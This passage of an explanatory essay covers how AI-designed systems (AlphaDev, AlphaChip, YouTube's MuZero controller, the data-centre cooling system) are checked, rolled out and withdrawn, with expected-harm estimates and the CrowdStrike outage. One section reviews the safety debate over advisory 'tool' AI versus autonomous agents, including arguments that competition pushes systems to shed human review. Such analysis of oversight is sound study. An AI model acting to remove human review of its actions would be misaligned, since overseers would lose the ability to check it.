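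Each paper also needs a 20- to 30-minute video in which an author explains it. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow them to reject a paper solely because the talk is poor. The rule covers a problem that a correctness check would miss, since a proof can be valid even if none of its authors can explain why it matters.

The organisers call these rules experiments, and submissions have risen despite the limit of five. STOC received about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years. Its organisers expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, and the STOC list shows 1,665. The number might have been higher without the limit, which restrains prolific authors but not growth in the number of authors. ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, tried to limit both by allowing 20 papers per author, but only one for authors new to the field's main conferences.

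STOC's committee has 99 members. If each paper needed three reviews and the members wrote them all, each member would write about 50 reviews, compared with 24 for 800 papers. Outside reviewers share the work, but their time is also limited.

### Should AI only advise?

Long before these systems existed, AI safety writers debated whether people could avoid danger by building AI that only gives advice. They were mainly concerned with future systems much more capable than those described here, so present cases can test parts of their arguments but not settle them.

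In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, distinguished tools from agents. An agent works out which action would best achieve a goal and then carries it out. A tool does the same calculation but shows the user the result, with its likely consequences and some alternatives. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which suggests a route and leaves the driving to the user. He thought people worried about powerful AI should give tools far more attention.

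The 2016 cooling system was a tool in Karnofsky's sense, and its operators could refuse any recommendation. It saved energy, and the operators learned from it. AlphaTensor's formulas fit his idea even better, because anyone can check them before using them. But the cooling operators asked to be relieved of the work, which suggests that people who have to act on a tool's advice hundreds of times a day may eventually let it act on its own.

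Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute Karnofsky was criticising, argued in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) that showing people a plan does not make it safe if they cannot judge it. A powerful planner might compute consequences too numerous and complicated for anyone to follow. To produce a useful summary, it would have to identify the consequences its users cared about, and that is a large part of the problem of making an agent safe.

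The mammography experiment supports his doubts about human judgement, since even experts often accepted wrong advice about a single image. AlphaTensor is a counterexample for tasks where checking an answer is much easier than finding it. The cooling trials fall in between. According to Luo and colleagues, building managers could easily recognise a violation in a particular situation but struggled to list all their requirements in advance. This suggests that showing people a proposed action helps more when its effects are immediate and visible than when they appear hours later or depend on many other decisions.

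Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, made a different objection in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). He argued that competition will favour agents even if tools are safer, because a system that waits for a person is slower and more expensive than one that acts on its own. He also expected agents to become more capable, because they can choose which actions to try and so collect the data most useful for learning.

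The cooling system followed this course within two years. Google removed human review because of the effort it required, though no competitor forced the change. The building trials also support Gwern's point about learning. The old controller repeated the same settings, so the networks could learn little about alternatives from its records, and the researchers preferred to train on data collected while the AI was in control.

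Borg's scheduler supports only half of his argument. It places tasks without waiting for anyone's approval, as he would expect, but Google chose a readable function for this, partly because engineers could debug it. There is even less reason to use an agent for sorting, because once AlphaDev had found a correct routine, running the network inside every program would only have made sorting slower.

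Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) offers an alternative to both the adviser and the general-purpose agent. He expected advanced AI to develop as a collection of services, each with a bounded task and limited time and resources. Some services could act on their own, and others could help develop or check new ones. Such a collection could give people very capable AI without a single system that pursued broad goals of its own.

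YouTube's rate controller and the cooling system resemble such services because each can choose only among permitted settings. These limits prevent many kinds of harm, but either system could still make a long run of poor choices among those settings.

Limits also need reviewing. In the building trials, the system had to respect 59 limits on its settings and 24 on the resulting conditions. Some combinations of these limits left it with no permitted action. Others were so tight that Trane's own controller broke them too, and the researchers had to work with the company to correct them.

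## How rollback and scale of use change the expected harm

Some defects get past every reviewer and test. The harm they do depends on how many people have the faulty code, how often they use it, and how soon someone can remove it.

### A simple estimate

Multiplying six quantities gives a rough figure:

expected harm = p × N × e × f × D × h

- p is the chance that a defect passes review.
- N is the number of uses per day.
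- e is the share of those uses exposed to the new version.
- f is the share of exposed uses that trigger the defect.
- D is the number of days until withdrawal.
- h is the harm per triggered use.

Withdrawing a faulty program does not undo all the harm it caused. If the program deleted the only copy of a file, for example, the file is still lost. Such harm needs to be counted separately, because a low total can hide it.

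The two examples below use invented numbers. They assume that both defects have already passed review (p = 1), and they count failures instead of harm (h = 1).

A library routine runs 10¹² times a day in programs around the world. All of them have the new version, which fails once in 10¹² uses, and the fault lasts 300 days:

10¹² × 1 × 10⁻¹² × 300 = 300 failures

A controller chooses the settings for 10⁷ video encodings a day. Engineers try it on 1 per cent of them, it spoils one in 1,000, and they withdraw it after a day:

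10⁷ × 0.01 × 10⁻³ × 1 = 100 failures

The controller is a billion times as likely as the library routine to fail on any single use. But the controller causes only a third as many failures, because it handles far fewer cases and the engineers remove it quickly.

The next table changes one term at a time. In the last row, one unit is the harm from a single library failure.

| Change to the invented numbers | Library | Controller |
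|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 100 |
| The controller handles every encoding, not 1% | 300 | 10,000 |
| Engineers take a week to withdraw the controller | 300 | 700 |
| Programs replace the library routine after 30 days | 30 | 100 |
| The library routine fails once in 10¹³ uses | 30 | 100 |
| A defect has a 1% chance of passing the library's review and a 10% chance of passing the controller's | 3 | 10 |
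| A spoiled encoding does ten times the harm of a library failure | 300 | 1,000 |

Every change reverses the ranking of the two systems by expected harm. Their totals differ by a factor of three, so changing any one term by more than that in the right direction is enough to reverse it. Engineers rarely know these quantities to within a factor of three, so the estimate is more useful for deciding which term to reduce than for ranking two systems.

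Mankowitz and colleagues estimate that programs call AlphaDev's sorting routines trillions of times a day. But DeepMind tested the routines on every possible ordering of the short lists they sort, so for whole numbers the chance that a wrong sort passed review was close to zero. The expected harm is therefore small even at that scale.

### What a small trial can detect

A staged rollout reduces e, and it also gives engineers a chance to find the defect before most users have it. If a defect affects a share f of uses, the chance that a trial of n uses includes at least one failure is

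1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

In the invented example, a one-day trial of the controller on 1 per cent of traffic covers 100,000 encodings. A fault that spoils one encoding in 1,000 would appear about 100 times, but one that spoils one in a million would have only about a 10 per cent chance of appearing. The engineers would probably see nothing wrong and extend the controller to all traffic, where it would spoil ten encodings a day. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing that fault in the trial, they would need about 3 million encodings, which would take a month at 1 per cent of traffic.

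A trial of the library routine would be almost useless for finding its fault. A trial covering one per cent of a day's use would make 10¹⁰ calls and have about a 1 per cent chance of producing even one failure. For faults this rare, a proof or an exhaustive test is far more useful than a cautious rollout.

### Taking a change back

A company that runs a central service can keep the old version ready and send work back to it. Once the engineers decide to withdraw a change, switching back may take only minutes. YouTube could probably return to its conventional rate controller this way.

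No one can roll back a library routine everywhere at once. The LLVM project can correct its source code in an afternoon, but that does not change existing programs. Depending on how its developers built it, a program either contains its own copy of the routine or shares a copy with other programs on the same computer. To replace a program's own copy, the developers have to get the corrected library, then rebuild, test and release the program, and users have to install it. To replace a shared copy, the supplier of the operating system or the program has to issue an update. LLVM removed its new std::sort algorithm from version 16 within weeks of release, but programs already built with that algorithm kept it.

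A single value of D does not show how unevenly uses move to a corrected routine. If half of them moved after 30 days and the other half after 570, the average would be 300 days. Some programs no longer have anyone to rebuild them, so they keep the defect for as long as people run them.

### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

A faulty release by the security company CrowdStrike shows how long recovery can take after a release is withdrawn. No search agent was involved, but the company published an unusually detailed account. Its product Falcon monitors customers' computers for signs of attack.

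Falcon received two kinds of update. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that new program code went first to the company's own staff, then to early adopters, and then to everyone else. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. CrowdStrike did not release files describing new attack patterns in stages, and customers could not delay them. The company treated these files as data instead of code, and wanted them to reach customers quickly because attackers keep changing their methods.

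In February 2024, a new version of CrowdStrike's Falcon introduced a type of pattern with 21 fields, but the code that filled those fields supplied only 20 values. According to the company's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), nobody noticed because the tests and the earliest patterns of this type accepted any value in the last field, so the program never tried to read the missing value. CrowdStrike released four such patterns in March and April, and all of them worked.

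On 19 July the company released a pattern that required a particular value in field 21. An automatic validator approved the pattern because the validator, too, was written on the assumption that there would be 21 values. When Falcon tried to read the 21st, it read memory beyond the end of the list, and Windows crashed.

Months of trouble-free use had therefore not revealed this defect. No use triggered it while every pattern ignored field 21, but almost every use did once a pattern used that field. A trained controller can fail in a similar way if users start uploading a kind of video that was absent from its tests.

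CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later. By then it had crashed about 8.5 million Windows devices, according to a Microsoft estimate cited in TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. The crashes seriously disrupted hospitals, airlines and other organisations.

Withdrawing the file protected computers that came online later, but it did not repair those that had already crashed. Many of them kept restarting and crashing, because Falcon loads early in start-up and a computer could fail before it downloaded the corrected file. The number of Windows computers running Falcon was back to about 99 per cent of its earlier level by 29 July, ten days after the release. In the estimate, D would be 78 minutes, but most of the harm came afterwards.

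Correcting the program itself took even longer. Engineers added the missing check on 25 July, and CrowdStrike planned to offer corrected versions to all customers by 9 August, three weeks after the crash. This was an emergency, and CrowdStrike had a direct connection to its customers' computers. A library project usually doesn't, so its corrections will probably take longer to reach everyone.

A staged rollout would have worked well here because the fault was common and obvious. If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to a random 1 per cent of the affected computers and waited for results, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. The company has since begun releasing these files in stages, with a waiting period between them, and now lets customers choose when to receive them. During the delay, some computers lack protection against the newest attacks.

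### Many copies of the same code

The 8.5 million devices were less than 1 per cent of all Windows devices. The crash was so disruptive because many organisations that people depend on ran the same software, and it failed for them on the same morning.

Suppose, as another invented example, that each of 1,000 hospitals has a one in 1,000 chance of losing its computer system on a given day. If they all use different software, about one hospital a day has a failure, and it can send urgent patients to its neighbours. If they all use the same software and a single defect stops it everywhere, all 1,000 hospitals fail together about once in three years. Both cases average one failure a day, but the shared failure does more harm because no neighbour can take the patients. The estimate leaves out this extra harm if it uses the same h for every failure.

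Using different software limits how far a fault spreads. CrowdStrike's faulty file did not affect Mac or Linux computers. Intel's C++ compiler is based on LLVM but normally uses the GNU project's standard library instead of LLVM's, so a fault in AlphaDev's routines would not reach programs built that way. But every additional version needs its own reviewers and maintainers, and running two versions side by side can cause problems, such as the mismatched checksums during Google's std::sort migration.

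Wide use also has an advantage, because someone may find a fault sooner when more people run the code. How much this helps depends on how quickly the faulty code is withdrawn. Suppose that, on average, one failure in 100 leads somebody to the cause. The invented library routine fails once a day, so its 300 failures could consist of 100 before the diagnosis and 200 during the 200 days in which programs adopt the correction. With ten times as many uses, the diagnosis would take 10 days instead of 100, but 2,000 failures would occur during the same 200 days of correction, raising the total from 300 to 2,100.

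The controller's engineers can switch it off almost as soon as they understand the problem. With ten times as many encodings in the trial, the hundredth failure would occur in about two and a half hours instead of a day, and the total number of failures would stay close to 100.

This assumes that people notice failures and report them to someone who can find the cause. Crashes are easy to notice, and CrowdStrike reverted its faulty update in little more than an hour. If a sorting routine misordered one list in 10¹², each affected user would see a single odd result, and few would suspect the standard library. Slightly blurred videos may also go unreported, even if many people watch them.

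### AlphaChip: a layout that cannot be withdrawn

Developers can still correct software, though slowly. Nobody can change a chip's layout after the chip is manufactured, so AlphaChip, Google's system for laying out chips, is the extreme case of a deployment that produces an artifact.

A chip consists of dozens of blocks. A block may contain a few hundred large components called *macros*, such as memory units, and millions of small logic gates. Designers have to fit these into a limited area while keeping the wires between them short. Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021), in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, treat this as a game. The board is a grid, typically with about 30 rows and 30 columns, and each move places one macro, starting with the largest. A conventional method then spreads out the gates. The score comes only at the end:

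reward = −wire length − 0.01 × congestion − 0.01 × density

Congestion measures how crowded the wire routes are, and density measures how tightly the components are packed. The program estimates the length of the wires connecting a group of components by adding the width and height of the smallest rectangle that contains them. For components at (1, 1), (4, 3) and (2, 6), the estimate is 3 + 5 = 8.

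AlphaChip learned placement as a game but did not use tree search. Its policy network gives every permitted grid cell a probability, and the program picks a cell without looking ahead. A standard training method called proximal policy optimisation then makes moves that led to better scores more likely, in small steps. (In a separate project, Google DeepMind used AlphaZero, which does look ahead, to improve the logic of circuits. The company called the results promising but named no chip that used them.)

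### Checks before manufacture

AlphaChip's score is only a quick substitute for what designers care about, such as a layout's speed and power use. Commercial design software can calculate these much more accurately, but this can take up to 72 hours, and AlphaChip needs tens of thousands of examples to learn from. Google therefore ran the full calculation only on finished layouts.

Mirhoseini and colleagues explain that later design steps cannot fix a chip layout if its slowest signal arrives well over 150 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) late or if congestion is above 1 per cent. On five blocks of a Google processor, the slowest signals were between 11 and 84 picoseconds late in AlphaChip's layouts and between 18 and 136 in those of Google's own designers, so both sets of layouts were usable. Three of the five layouts from RePlAce, an academic placement program, were not. However, AlphaChip's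 total delay across all late signals was worse than the designers' on three of the five blocks.

In a blind test in May 2020, the engineer responsible for each of 20 blocks ranked anonymous layouts by their final measurements, and seven experts reviewed the rankings. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) report in *That Chip Has Sailed* that AlphaChip came first most often, followed by human designers and then two commercial programs. They add that the team building Google's processors took a long time to trust AlphaChip's layouts, even after it was ahead on the measurements. That caution was reasonable because the team could not have withdrawn a poor layout later.

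Google first sent AlphaChip layouts for manufacture in August 2020, covering ten blocks of the TPU v5e, one of its AI processors. Fifteen blocks of the TPU v5p followed in September 2021 and 25 blocks of Trillium in October 2022. In March 2024 Google adopted seven layouts for Axion, a general-purpose processor for data centres. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* adds that the chip company MediaTek has extended the method for its most advanced chips.

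### The dispute over AlphaChip's results

Outside researchers have disputed whether AlphaChip is better than older methods. Many favour *simulated annealing*, which starts with a complete layout and repeatedly moves or swaps components. It keeps every improvement and also accepts some changes that make the layout worse, to avoid getting stuck.

In early 2023 a group at the University of California, San Diego, reported that annealing and commercial software did better than Google's public code. Igor Markov's *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (2024) combined this study with an unpublished one from inside Google and reached the same conclusion. Markov also objected that Google had withheld important methods and the data for its own chips, and alleged misconduct.

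Goldie and colleagues deny the allegations and point out that Markov co-wrote the unpublished study and worked for a company that sells competing software. Their main technical objection is that the San Diego group did not run AlphaChip properly. The group left out the practice on earlier chips, used 26 processes to collect experience instead of 512, stopped training too early, and tested on older chip technology.

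The group then repeated its work with most of these objections in mind in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023, since extended to late 2025). They started from the trained network that Google released in August 2024, doubled the recommended length of training, used 256 collecting processes and added designs in 7-nanometre technology. Annealing and human designers still produced better layouts, with far less computing. On a design with 532 macros, AlphaChip failed to learn from scratch. Training it on other blocks first fixed this, but annealing still did better.

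They also compared AlphaChip's score with the final measurements for 30 good layouts of one design. The rank correlation was 0.40 for wire length, 0.32 for power and only 0.05 for the slowest signal, where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation. Responding to a similar result in the group's first study, Goldie and colleagues said the scores used in machine learning often match the real goal only weakly. That is true, but a weak match makes the full calculation before manufacture more important.

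Nature investigated the original paper and in September 2024 published an addendum instead of a retraction. Goldie and colleagues say the investigation found entirely in their favour, while Markov says the addendum left all his major concerns unanswered. Google and DeepMind did not provide any results on public test designs when Communications of the ACM asked for them. Cheng and colleagues knew of no published reproduction by an outside group as of November 2025.

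The two sides' results may be compatible. Google compared AlphaChip with its own designers on its own chips, while the critics compared it with annealing on public designs. AlphaChip could have improved Google's processors even if another method would have improved them more, but only Google has the data to check this.

The dispute is about efficiency, not whether the chips work. AlphaChip decides where components go but does not change what they do or how they connect, and engineers check the timing before manufacture. A mediocre layout that passes these checks has longer wires and uses somewhat more power for the life of the chip. If a layout wasted 2 watts on each of 100,000 chips for five years (these numbers are also invented), it would waste about 8.8 million kilowatt-hours.

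Google had sent 50 AlphaChip layouts for manufacture by February 2023, when the San Diego group published its first criticism. A manufacturer can test a first batch of chips before ordering the rest, which limits exposure much as a staged rollout does. But if the test reveals a serious fault, the designers must correct the layout and have new chips made.

### The cases compared

For each of the main cases, the table lists the terms of the estimate that are easiest to compare. The last column describes harm that would remain after engineers withdrew a faulty version or, for AlphaChip, stopped making the chip.

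| Case | Check before use | Exposure | Speed of withdrawal | Lasting harm from a defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaTensor's formulas | Exact algebra, with separate tests of speed and rounding | No publicly confirmed production use | Slow if a library adopted them | Inaccurate results that people had already used |
| AlphaDev's sorting routines | Every ordering of three to five items, and public code review | Trillions of calls a day, by DeepMind's estimate | Slow, as programs need rebuilding or updating | Wrong results that programs had already stored |
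| AlphaDev's hash function | Sample keys and a trial in production | Trillions of uses a day in 2023, but newer versions of Abseil have replaced it | Slow, as programs built earlier keep it | Little, as most faults would only slow programs down |
| MuZero on YouTube | Test clips in research, but no published launch tests | Most YouTube videos, according to a developer in 2022 | Probably quick for new encodings | Poor copies until YouTube encodes the videos again |
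| AlphaEvolve's function for Borg | Simulation, newer data and readable code | All of Google's data centres | Quick for new tasks, slower for running ones | Computing capacity already wasted |
| Data-centre cooling | Automatic limits on every action | Several data centres in 2018 | Quick, as conventional rules can take over | Damaged equipment if the limits failed |
| AlphaChip's layouts | Design software and engineers | Every chip made from the design | Impossible for chips already made | Slower or less efficient chips for their working life |
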